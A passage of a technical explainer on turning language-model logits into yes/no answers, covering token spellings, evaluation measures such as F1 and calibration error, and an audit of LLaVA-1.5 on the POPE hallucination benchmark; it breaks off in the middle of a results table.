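# Reading yes/no answers from the logits of language models

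## What a yes/no readout is and what it measures

A yes/no readout is a rule that turns a language model's output into one of two answers. Researchers need such a rule when they ask a model a closed question ("Is there a dog in the image?", "Does this message break the policy?") and want a label they can count. One method is to let the model write its reply and search the reply for "yes" or "no". The other uses the scores that the model computes, at the point where the reply would begin, for every piece of text that could come next. Anyone with access to those scores can compare the one for "Yes" with the one for "No" without generating a reply. The two methods usually agree. When they disagree, or when research groups choose different scores to compare, the same model can get very different marks on the same questions.

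### From text to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word has its own token, while a rarer one is split into several. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) note in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, represents "positive" as a single token but the capitalised "Positive" as two. In many vocabularies, a token also includes the space before the word, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with separate scores.

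For any input the model computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit. A teaching notebook, Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, shows this with GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The phrase "This weekend I plan to" is five tokens long, and the model returns a table of five rows by 50,257 columns. Each row scores the token that follows one position in the phrase, so the last row scores the token that nobody has written yet. The softmax function turns that row into probabilities:

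$$P(k) = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{u_i}}$$

Here u_k is the logit of token k and K is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. In the notebook's example, " go" has a probability of 5.8%, " take" 5.3% and " attend" 3.9%. After "To be or not to", the token " be" has a probability of 96.4%.

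To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding would continue the first phrase with " go" and the second with " be", but the resulting text would not show that " go" had a probability of only 6%.

### From two logits to an answer

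Take a prompt that ends "Is there a dog in the image? Answer:" and suppose, with invented numbers, that the next-token logits are 21.0 for " Yes" and 19.5 for " No". The margin is the first minus the second, 1.5. It is positive, so the readout gives "yes". Rescaling the two probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives the two-way probability:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{21.0}}{e^{21.0} + e^{19.5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

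The middle expression is the logistic function of the margin. It equals 0.5 when the margin is zero, and approaches 1 as the margin becomes more positive and 0 as it becomes more negative. The sum over the whole vocabulary cancels, so the result would still be 0.82 if " Yes" and " No" together held only a tenth of the total probability.

*RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) reports margins from small vision-language models, which take an image along with text. A margin of +2.016 corresponds to a probability of 0.882, one of +0.156 to 0.539 and one of −0.234 to 0.442. The last two come from the same model, photograph and question. Comparing lowercase "yes" with lowercase "no" gave −0.234 and the wrong answer, while comparing the best-scoring spelling of each word gave +0.156 and the right answer.

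To specify a readout fully, one has to fix five things:

- the prompt, meaning everything the model receives, down to the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply;
- the position whose logits one reads, usually that of the first token of the reply;
- the candidate set, the tokens that count as "yes" and those that count as "no";
- the combining rule, which makes one score per answer out of several tokens, for instance by taking the highest logit or by adding up probabilities;
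- the tie rule, for equal scores.

The tie rule rarely matters much, but published readouts differ on it. Zeng and colleagues count a tie as "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, count a tie as "no", along with every negative margin. Ties occur because models often run with 16-bit numbers. When Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran the same 3,000 questions through a model a second time, 2,998 decisions were the same, and the other two were within one rounding step of a tie.

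### Why read logits when the model can write

The most obvious reason to read an answer from the logits is speed. Getting the logits of the first reply token takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over the prompt, whereas a written reply takes another pass for each additional token. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. Its median response took 0.15 seconds, against 1.89 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and cost about 277 times less. Some of that gap arises because the models are different and GPT-6 did some reasoning before it answered. JEV also scored 7 to 28 points lower than GPT-6 on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. That is roughly what one would expect on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, since JEV doesn't write any out.

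Logits also give a graded score, whereas a written "yes" looks the same whether the two-way probability behind it was 0.51 or 0.99. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) wanted to send the most doubtful 5% of a model's answers to a human reviewer, and they couldn't pick out that 5% from the written verdicts alone. They call the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability.

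Parsing can also introduce errors, because a program that searches a reply for "yes" or "no" can find neither, or find the wrong one. Jayakumar and Thilak had this problem with InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. Their text parser scored it as if it had answered "yes" to everything, while a logit readout of the same model gave respectable results.

A logit readout cannot fail in that way, but it returns an answer even when the model was about to write something else, such as "The" or "Sorry". Jayakumar and Thilak prove that greedy decoding and a comparison of the highest "yes" logit with the highest "no" logit give the same answer, ties aside, if the highest logit in the entire vocabulary belongs to a token in the candidate set. Otherwise, the two answers may differ.

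The other limitation is access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned at most the five most likely tokens at each position, each with its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability, so 0 means certainty). If "No" is not among the five, nobody outside the company can compute the margin.

### Where people use it

The LM Evaluation Harness, a common benchmarking program, scores each option of a multiple-choice question by its log-likelihood, the log-probability of the option given the question (*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, 2026). Judge models grade their own output or that of other models. The score is the probability they assign to "YES" when asked whether an answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder used this score for mathematics problems.

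Safety classifiers work the same way. *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents a Google content filter whose prompt states a policy and instructs the model to start its reply with "Yes" or "No". Its violation score is the two-way probability modified by two adjustable constants, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the same formula to images. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation tools, describes using a threshold of 0.5 to turn the ShieldGemma score into a decision. The method also works with other answer words, and *TWGuard* (2026) takes a graded score from the first output token of Llama Guard, a Meta filter that replies "safe" or "unsafe".

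*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates confidence by having a model check a proposed answer, then dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of models, use the margin to measure the effect of an intervention. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the margin was −3.96, a strong lean towards "NO". The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19. But the same injection raised the margin by 3.22 on factual control questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the increase does not show that the model detected the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports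 both the difference in logits and the rise in the probability of "yes" after an injection.

### BoolQ and POPE

Much of the evidence on readouts comes from two collections of questions. One is *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), in which each question is about a passage of text. The researchers took queries that people had typed into Google and kept those that opened with a word such as "did", "is" or "can". Annotators then found a Wikipedia passage containing the answer and marked the answer yes or no. With some questions from an older dataset, the collection has about 16,000 questions, including 9,400 for training, 3,200 for development and 3,200 for testing.

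One question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the team reached the finals once and lost, so a reader has to infer the "no". Fewer than 40% of the questions Clark and colleagues examined could be answered by recognizing a paraphrase in the passage.

In BoolQ's training set, 62.31% of the answers are yes, so always answering yes gets about 62% right. When three of the researchers carefully relabelled 110 examples, their labels matched the originals 90% of the time. Of the eleven mismatches, six were debatable and five were plain errors. A model that scores well above 90% is therefore probably matching some labels that it shouldn't.

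POPE tests vision-language models for object hallucination, which means reporting objects that are not in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, chose 500 photographs with known contents and wrote six questions about each from the template "Is there a {object} in the image?" Three of the six name an object that is present and the other three name an absent one, so the correct answer is yes for half of the 3,000 questions.

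The three splits differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split draws them at random. The popular split takes the objects most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial split takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a refrigerator when the photograph shows a kitchen without one. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random split to 81.4% on the popular split and 74.4% on the adversarial split. Li and colleagues identified answers by matching text, and warn that models sometimes reply without using "yes" or "no".

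### The measures

Every answer to a yes/no question falls into one of four groups. Jayakumar and Thilak give the counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on the adversarial split of POPE: 1,174 true positives (the model said "yes" and was right), 1,318 true negatives ("no", right), 182 false positives ("yes", wrong) and 326 false negatives ("no", wrong). Five measures follow from these counts.

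| Measure | Definition | For LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers out of all answers | (1,174 + 1,318) / 3,000 = 0.831 |
| Precision | right answers out of all "yes" answers | 1,174 / (1,174 + 182) = 0.866 |
| Recall | "yes" answers out of all questions whose answer is yes | 1,174 / (1,174 + 326) = 0.783 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2,348 / (2,348 + 182 + 326) = 0.822 |
| Yes-rate | "yes" answers out of all answers | (1,174 + 182) / 3,000 = 0.452 |

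F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is the headline figure on POPE. It has an awkward property. True negatives do not enter the formula, so a model that says "yes" to everything does rather well. On a balanced set of 3,000 it collects 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives:

F1 = 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,500 + 0) = 0.667

A coin flip would have the same accuracy, 0.5, but an F1 of only 0.5. Always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0. If 62.31% of the correct answers were "yes", as in BoolQ, always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.768.

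This happens with real models. Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT said "yes" to every question on two of the three splits, with accuracy 50.00 and F1 66.67. The same effect weakens their argument that POPE scores hardly change when the question is reworded. They tested four wordings on an early version of LLaVA and got F1 scores between 66.67 and 68.65, but that model said "yes" to more than 95% of the questions under the standard wording. A model that says "yes" to nearly every question will score close to 66.67 whatever the wording, so an F1 near that value is a reason to check the yes-rate.

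Unlike these five measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the line between "yes" and "no" lies. Gulati and Wunder define it as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative item, where a pair counts 1 if the positive item has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower and one half if the two are equal. Suppose three questions with the answer yes have margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and two with the answer no have margins of 0.1 and −1.0. Five of the six pairs are in the right order (−0.3 against 0.1 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. Replacing each margin with just "yes" or "no" turns three of the six pairs into ties, which lowers the sum from 5 to 3.5 and the AUROC to 0.58. Adding 3 to every margin would turn all five answers into "yes" but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

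The last measure concerns the probabilities themselves. A high one is no proof of a right answer. In OpenAI's example, a model judged with 99.59% probability that an article was sufficient to answer a question which it covered only in part. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 75%, three quarters turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, and ten more have 0.6 and six are right, then

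ECE = (10/20) × |0.9 − 0.7| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

The result depends on the grouping. Giovannotti and Gammerman use ten groups, and Zeng and colleagues use fifteen. The result also depends on whether one compares the confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer is right, or the probability of "yes" with how often the true answer is yes. For one small model on 500 POPE questions, with a single readout, Zeng and colleagues report 0.056 for the first comparison and 0.047 for the second.

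## Which tokens spell "yes" and "no", and how the prompt selects among them

The dog example compared " Yes" with " No", each with a space in front, but most vocabularies also contain other spellings of both words, so a readout must specify its tokens by number. The right numbers depend on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and on the last few characters of the prompt.

### One word, several numbers

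Each answer word can begin with a capital or not, and with a space or not, which makes four spellings of each. Jayakumar and Thilak list the eight resulting entries for Llama 2:

| Spelling | Token number for yes | Token number for no |
|---|---|---|
| lowercase, no space | 3582 | 1217 |
| capitalised, no space | 8241 | 3782 |
| lowercase, leading space | 4874 | 694 |
| capitalised, leading space | 3869 | 1939 |

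Llama 2 uses SentencePiece, a tokenizer that treats the space as an ordinary character and writes it as ▁, so token 3869 is stored as "▁Yes". According to a comment in Hugging Face's Llama tokenizer code, SentencePiece always adds a ▁ to the beginning of the text it receives, so encoding the bare string "Yes" also gives 3869. Token 8241 is for places where no space comes before the word, such as after a quotation mark or a line break. Jayakumar and Thilak describe 8241 as the start-of-sentence form, which is misleading because a text that opens with "Yes" begins with 3869.

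GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen use byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Llama 2 uses the same kind of merging, so the practical difference is in how the tokenizers treat spaces. GPT-style tokenizers normally add nothing to the start of a text, so "Yes" gives the token without a space and " Yes" gives the token with one. Before any merging, the training software splits the text just to the left of each space. The resulting tokens can therefore begin with a space but cannot end with one (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*).

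Token numbers do not carry over between vocabularies. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) lists the answer label "A" as token 32 in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 29509 in Mistral 7B v0.3 and 235280 in Gemma 2 9B. Even models from the same company can have different vocabularies. According to Keras' *MistralTokenizer* documentation, some Mistral models use SentencePiece, while others, such as Magistral, use a byte-level BPE vocabulary called Tekken.

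### How the end of the prompt selects a spelling

In ordinary text, "Answer: Yes" is split into the tokens "Answer", ":" and " Yes". If a prompt ends at the colon, the natural next token is therefore " Yes", with its leading space. LLaVA-1.5's template ends in "ASSISTANT:", and all 9,000 of its replies in Jayakumar and Thilak's test began with " Yes" or " No", including the space.

Many chat templates end in a line break instead. Qwen's puts the word "assistant" at the end of one line, and the reply starts on the next, so the first token is usually "Yes" with no leading space. The same model can therefore answer the same question with a different first token in a plain prompt than in a chat template.

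The less likely spelling still gets some probability. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Irrelevant Top Log Probabilities in openai.Completions*, a user found both "Yes", with a log-probability of −0.0077 (99.2%), and " Yes", with −4.965 (0.7%), at the same position. Ignoring " Yes" would hardly matter here, but a readout that compared only " Yes" with " No" would have used less than 1% of the probability.

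Some chat templates put a space before each reply. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* shows one and warns users to put only one space between turns. That may be why Jayakumar and Thilak found the same yes and no tokens in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral when they ran 500 questions with LLaVA's "ASSISTANT:" ending and again with the model's own template. The first token was always 5592 for yes or 1770 for no.

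### How a lookup goes wrong

Programmers usually get these numbers by passing the word to the tokenizer's `encode` function and taking the first number it returns. That often fails, because many tokenizers put a beginning-of-text marker before the text. In the documentation of PyTorch's *MistralTokenizer*, "Hello world!" is encoded as 1, 31587, 29644, 102, 2, where 1 marks the beginning and 2 the end. A program that takes the first number for "Yes" and for "No" gets 1 both times, so the margin is zero on every question and the tie rule gives them all the same answer. Taking the last number would have the same result, because it would always be the end marker.

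The space that SentencePiece adds is harder to notice. When Jayakumar and Thilak encoded the spellings for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, they got one token for "Yes", 5592, but two for " Yes", 28705 followed by 5592. They took this to mean that the space-prefixed words have no single token in Mistral's vocabulary, and left them out of the candidate set.

Mistral AI's *Boundaries and Token Healing* suggests a different explanation. The company's first tokenizers add a space at every encoding step, so "Yes" becomes "▁Yes" before the lookup, and " Yes" becomes "▁▁Yes", with two spaces. This explains both results if 5592 is "▁Yes" and 28705 is a lone "▁". If 5592 were plain "Yes", encoding "Yes" would also have produced a token for the added space.

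Calling `convert_ids_to_tokens(5592)` can check this, because it returns the vocabulary entry as stored. If it returns "▁Yes", the space is part of the token. The mislabelling did not harm Jayakumar and Thilak's scores, since their set contained the two tokens that the model actually produced. But they kept only the space-prefixed tokens, and the lack of spellings without a space could matter under a template that ends in a line break.

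The more familiar `decode` function doesn't help here because it often strips the leading space. In *Llama2 tokenizer duplicate ids*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user asked why tokens 29909 and 319 both print as "A". The answer was that `convert_ids_to_tokens` shows "A" for the first and "▁A" for the second. In GPT-style vocabularies, this function usually shows the space as "Ġ". What `decode` prints may also depend on the library version. SemanticDiff's *fix the way we convert tokens to strings to keep leading spaces* shows a change to the Llama tokenizer in Transformers that the developers labelled a "breaking fix".

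The same kind of difference can occur in the prompt. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two ways of building one Llama 2 chat prompt. Hugging Face's template assembles the text first and then encodes it, while the training program Axolotl encodes the pieces separately and joins the token IDs. The opening bracket of the instruction marker becomes token 29961 with Hugging Face's template and 518 with Axolotl, but both print as "[". Someone who trains a model with one program and reads its logits with the other therefore gives the model a slightly unfamiliar prompt.

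Some methods keep every token that `encode` returns instead of choosing one. *TAD* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination in audio-language models, tokenizes each spelling of yes and no and puts the resulting tokens into a yes set and a no set. This works if every spelling is a single token. With the Mistral tokenizer above, however, " Yes" and " No" would both add the lone-space token, 28705, to their sets.

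If the lone space has a logit of 22.0, and yes and no have their earlier logits of 21.0 and 19.5, a readout that compares the highest logit in each set gives a tie at 22.0. One that adds up the probabilities in each set gives yes a two-way probability of 0.56 instead of the correct 0.82. Deleting any token that appears in both sets fixes both errors.

A safer way to find an answer's token is to encode the full prompt with the answer attached ("... Answer: Yes") and again without it, then take the token that appears only in the longer version. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* identified its labels in the context of the prompt for this reason. Jayakumar and Thilak also recommend running 100 questions through the model with the exact template, recording the highest-scoring first token each time, and adding any missing spellings to the candidate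 set.

### Answers without a token of their own

"Yes" and "No" are so common that most vocabularies have a single token for each, but other labels can take more than one. In a second experiment, Giovannotti and Gammerman asked Llama 2 whether film reviews were positive or negative. Neither "Positive" nor "Negative" was a single token, so they used "Pos" and "Neg". Both are in the vocabulary with a leading space, but only "Pos" is there without one, so in that case the researchers set every score for "Neg" to 0.

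Results for the pair without spaces were worse, both in calibration and in ranking the reviews, and Giovannotti and Gammerman attribute this to the missing token. If the 0 stands in for a logit, the margin is the logit of "Pos" alone. If it stands in for a probability, the two-way probability of "Pos" is 1 for every review. A program should stop with an error when a label is missing, because any number put in its place will produce scores that look usable.

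If a label is split into two tokens, you can score the whole word by multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, or you can use different labels. Reading only the first token is riskier, because a fragment like "Pos" can also begin unrelated words such as "Post".

Each language needs its own lookup of the tokens for yes and no. Giobergia, in *MINDS at GSI:detect* (2026), asked Qwen 2.5 14B in Italian whether texts contained gender stereotypes and read the logits of "si" and "no". Standard Italian spells yes with an accent, "sì", while "si" is a pronoun. The prompt specified "si" and included 20 worked examples, which probably helped establish that spelling. With only a bare question in the prompt, a readout might need the logits of both spellings. "No" is the same word in Italian and English, so reading "si" and "no" would count an English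 "no" but miss an English "yes".

Giobergia used a regression on the two logits, rather than the sign of their margin, to predict what share of four human annotators had seen a stereotype. The best version had a mean squared error of 0.110, against 0.180 for a constant guess of one half, so the logits of the unaccented "si" and of "no" carried information about the answer.

Chinese has no spaces between words, and tokens can run across word boundaries. For example, Xu and colleagues note that 是一个 ("is a") is one token in Qwen3's vocabulary. Its first character, 是, can also mean "yes". A readout that counts only the token 是 would miss the first token of a reply that begins with 是一个.

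### A space in the prompt or a space in the answer

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines how a single space affects benchmark scores. It uses multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D, so its numbers apply to yes and no only by analogy. It compares two ways of ending the same prompt. The first ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the letters with a leading space (" A", " B" and so on). The second includes the space in the prompt ("Answer: ") and reads the bare letters.

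According to *Mind the Gap*, the creators of the MMLU benchmark tokenized the space together with the answer letter, Santurkar and colleagues put the space in the prompt, and the evaluation program Lighteval varied between datasets.

The main test covered 15 open models on MMLU's 14,042 questions from 57 subjects. All 15 were more accurate when the space was part of the answer token. Selected results follow, with ECE in percentage points (2.58 means 0.0258).

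| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space in answer token | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space in answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Which model comes first depends on where the space before the answer goes. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads by 0.38 points when the space is in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B leads by 0.64 when it is in the token.

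*Mind the Gap* reports differences of up to 11%, but the median gain on MMLU was 0.74 points, and eight of the 15 models gained less than one point. The gain was not statistically significant for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but its detailed results show a rise of that size, from 63.3 to 75.0, on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. Calibration usually improved, but ECE rose for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and slightly for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B Instruct.

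In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, five worked examples in the prompt reduced the gain from 2.46 points to 1.88. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to 0.47 points (from 69.64 to 70.11) and was no longer significant, although ECE still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. By the end of a chain of reasoning, the preceding text has often determined the next letter, and a slightly odd space is unlikely to change it. The model's gains on translated versions of MMLU ranged from 2.3 points in German to 4.3 in Chinese.

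Matching the answer token to the letters in the prompt's list of options did not improve accuracy. The list shows each letter without a space, so the bare letter is the token that appears next to the right option, yet the space-prefixed letters did better. When *Mind the Gap* put a space before every letter in the list, so that the space-prefixed letters matched it exactly, their accuracy fell slightly, from 63.93 to 63.25.

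Another variation replaced the letters with the numbers 1 to 4. Llama 3.1 always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both ways of ending the prompt produce the same tokens, and both accuracies were 62.21. The difference in accuracy with letters therefore comes from where the token boundary falls, since the visible text is the same either way.

The closest evidence for yes and no comes from Giovannotti and Gammerman's BoolQ experiment with Llama 2 7B. They kept the same prompt, ending in "Answer:", and changed only which tokens they read. With two-way probabilities, both " Yes"/" No" and "Yes"/"No" ranked the questions well. With full-vocabulary probabilities, the pair without spaces was badly calibrated at every setting they tried. Tokens that do not fit the prompt can therefore carry information about the answer even when their probabilities are of little use without adjustment.

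### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The probable cause of these differences is what Xu and colleagues call the partial token problem. A prompt runs into it when it stops partway through a token that the full text would contain. Encoding the prompt and the answer separately should give the same tokens as encoding them together:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{answer}) = \text{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{answer})$$

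Tokenizing "Answer: " and "A" separately gives "Answer", ":", " ", "A", while tokenizing them together gives "Answer", ":", " A". The tokenizer would never produce the first sequence from a complete text, so the model has hardly seen it in training. A lone space token after the colon is also evidence against a letter coming next, because in the training data the space and the letter would have been a single token.

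Xu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with Llama 3.2 1B and the prompt " natural language processin". The model gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. Training texts almost always contain " processing" as one token, so the fragments " process" and "in" are evidence that the word is a different one. The entire phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ when tokenized normally and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ when split before the "g", about 30 million times lower.

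The main experiment used a very easy task, repeating a sentence. The prompt already included the start of the repetition, which ended either at a token boundary or inside a token. Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly 93.9% of the time in the first case and 15.4% in the second. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 27.1% in German and from 99.2% to 5.2% on computer code. Across all models, the drop was between about 60 and 96 percentage points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse, possibly because they have learned the tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly.

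These drops are far larger than the point or two that accuracy falls on MMLU because of a space, partly because the repetition task requires the correct token to beat the entire vocabulary, while a multiple-choice or yes/no readout compares a few tokens with each other. Suppose " Yes" and " No" have logits of 21.0 and 19.5 after "Answer:", and the bare words have 14.0 and 12.5 after "Answer: ". Both logits are lower by 7, so the margin is still 1.5 and the answer is the same. The answer changes only if the logits fall by different amounts. If the logit for "No" had fallen by just 5, it would be 14.5, and the answer would change to "No". A readout that also records the valid mass might catch the problem in both cases, because the combined probability of the two words would probably have fallen sharply.

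Xu and colleagues consider English mostly safe if prompts end in a complete word with no trailing space, and chat mostly safe because special markers separate the prompt from the reply. But Mistral AI points out that prefilling the reply creates a new boundary inside it. *Mind the Gap* prefilled its chat-tuned models' replies with "Answer:", with or without a trailing space.

Token healing and ByteSampler are general fixes for prompts that end partway through a token. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy to 99.1% in Chinese, 83.2% in German and 94.1% on code. ByteSampler considers every sequence of tokens that could cover the end of the prompt. It reached 100% in all three, using about one extra forward pass on average. For an English yes/no question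 that ends in "Answer: ", deleting the last space and reading the logits of " Yes" and " No" is enough.

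## A worked case of comparing the wrong tokens: LLaVA-1.5 on POPE

A readout that compares the wrong spellings still answers every question, so the mistake is easy to miss. Jayakumar and Thilak describe such a case in their October 2026 audit of POPE. To test an idea for reducing hallucination, they first measured the F1 of an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. They got 82.21 out of 100, while three papers they planned to compare against reported 73.54, 79.30 and 81.00 for the same model. In the evaluation code, they found a readout that compared only two logits, token 3582 for yes and token 1217 for no.

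Those are the Llama 2 token IDs for lowercase "yes" and "no" without a leading space, but LLaVA's replies begin with a space-prefixed token. Across the 9,000 greedy replies from the three splits, the first token was " Yes" (3869) 3,893 times, " No" (1939) 5,107 times, and never 3582 or 1217.

### The adversarial split by hand

The audit applied two rules to the same logits. The two-token rule gives "yes" if the logit of token 3582 is higher than that of token 1217. The eight-token rule uses all four spellings of each word and gives "yes" if the highest yes logit is higher than the highest no logit. Because the model's top token was always one of the eight, this rule reproduces the answer the model would have written, except in ties.

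| Outcome on the adversarial split | Eight-token rule | Change | Two-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,174 | +264 | 1,438 |
| False negatives | 326 | −264 | 62 |
| False positives | 182 | +660 | 842 |
| True negatives | 1,318 | −660 | 658 |

The model answered " No" to 1,318 + 326 = 1,644 questions, and the two-token rule turned 924 of those answers (56%) into "yes". Of these changes, 660 turned a correct "no" into a false positive, and 264 turned a wrong "no" into a true positive by luck. The rule changed none of the 1,356 " Yes" answers.

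F1 therefore fell from 0.8221 to 2,876 / (2,876 + 842 + 62) = 0.7608.

Comparing the wrong tokens raised the yes-rate from 0.452 to 0.760, although only half of the correct answers are yes. Recall also rose, from 0.783 to 0.959, so anyone who looked at recall alone would have preferred the wrong tokens. Precision fell from 0.866 to 0.631.

The 6.13-point drop in F1 understates how much worse the results became, because F1 penalizes excess "yes" answers only lightly. Accuracy fell by 13 points, from 0.831 to 0.699.

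The error was smaller on the other two splits:

| Split | F1, eight tokens | F1, two tokens | Yes-rate, eight tokens | Yes-rate, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.8221 | 0.7608 | 0.452 | 0.760 |
| Popular | 0.8498 | 0.7961 | 0.434 | 0.707 |
| Random | 0.8713 | 0.8397 | 0.411 | 0.644 |

*RePOPE* (2025), a study of labelling errors in the benchmark, states that the three splits share their yes-questions. The audit's counts for yes-questions are identical on the popular and random splits (1,191 true positives and 309 false negatives) but slightly different on the adversarial split. The recall that Li and colleagues reported for InstructBLIP also differs only on the adversarial split (93.33, compared with 93.93 on the other two), so the question files may not match exactly.

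The differences between splits therefore come almost entirely from questions about absent objects. The two-token rule reversed 50% of the correct "no" answers on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular split and 31% on the random split.

### Why the errors almost all go one way

If " No" has the highest logit in the vocabulary, the tokens below it can still be in any order. With logits of 21 for " No", 15 for "yes" and 14 for "no", the two-token rule gives "yes". If the logits of "yes" and "no" are swapped, the rule gives "no". The model would write " No" in both cases.

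The counts suggest that the lowercase pair was related to the model's answer. An unrelated pair should reverse " Yes" answers about as often as it leaves " No" answers unchanged, but this pair reversed none of the 3,893 " Yes" answers. On every split, it reversed about 81% of the " No" answers when the object was in the image, compared with 31% to 50% when the object was absent.

One simple explanation is that the margin between lowercase "yes" and "no" rises and falls with the margin between " Yes" and " No", but is higher by a roughly constant amount. If that amount is 1.5, a true margin of +0.7 becomes +2.2, and the answer is still yes. A weak "no" at −0.9 becomes +0.6 and changes to yes, while a firm "no" at −2.0 becomes −0.5 and stays no. The shift therefore changes only weak "no" answers.

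The model's mistaken "no" answers were weaker than its correct ones. In a second pass over the adversarial split, Jayakumar and Thilak saved the gap between the highest yes logit and the highest no logit. It averaged 0.962 for false negatives and 1.482 for true negatives, with standard deviations of 0.681 and 0.670. If the gaps in each group were normally distributed, an offset of 1.5 would reverse about 79% of the false negatives and 51% of the true negatives. The actual shares in the audit were 81% and 50%, a good fit for one made-up constant, though the normal distribution is only an approximation. The declining reversal rates on the easier splits are also consistent with such an offset, because a model can rule out a randomly chosen object more firmly than one that often appears in such scenes.

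The audit's records show which of the two lowercase logits was higher but not their values, so nobody can use them to check the offset directly or to explain why the lowercase pair leaned towards yes. Jayakumar and Thilak say only that the excluded logits "may track the model's lean".

It would not be surprising if they did. Different spellings of a word appear in similar contexts, so training probably gives them similar output weights. A dog in the image that raises the logit of " Yes" would then also raise the logit of "yes". Giovannotti and Gammerman's result on BoolQ, where the pair without spaces still ranked the questions well, also suggests this.

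A formula connects the two scores. If φ is the share of false negatives that the two-token rule changes to yes and ρ is the share of true negatives, then

$$F1_{2} = \frac{2(TP + \varphi FN)}{2(TP + \varphi FN) + FP + \rho\, TN + (1-\varphi) FN}$$

where TP, FN, FP and TN are the eight-token counts. With φ = 264/326 and ρ = 660/1,318 it returns 0.7608, as it must, since both rates come from the same records. One might hope to use it to convert other people's scores, but the adversarial rates predict 0.7690 for the popular split and 0.7761 for the random one, when the measured values were 0.7961 and 0.8397. Someone who has only a two-token score needs to run the model again.

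### Four more models

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the test on four other vision-language models, again with 3,000 questions per split. They applied LLaVA-1.5's two token numbers, then its eight, and then a set that they looked up in each model's own tokenizer. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

| Model | Vocabulary | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Tokens from the model's own tokenizer |
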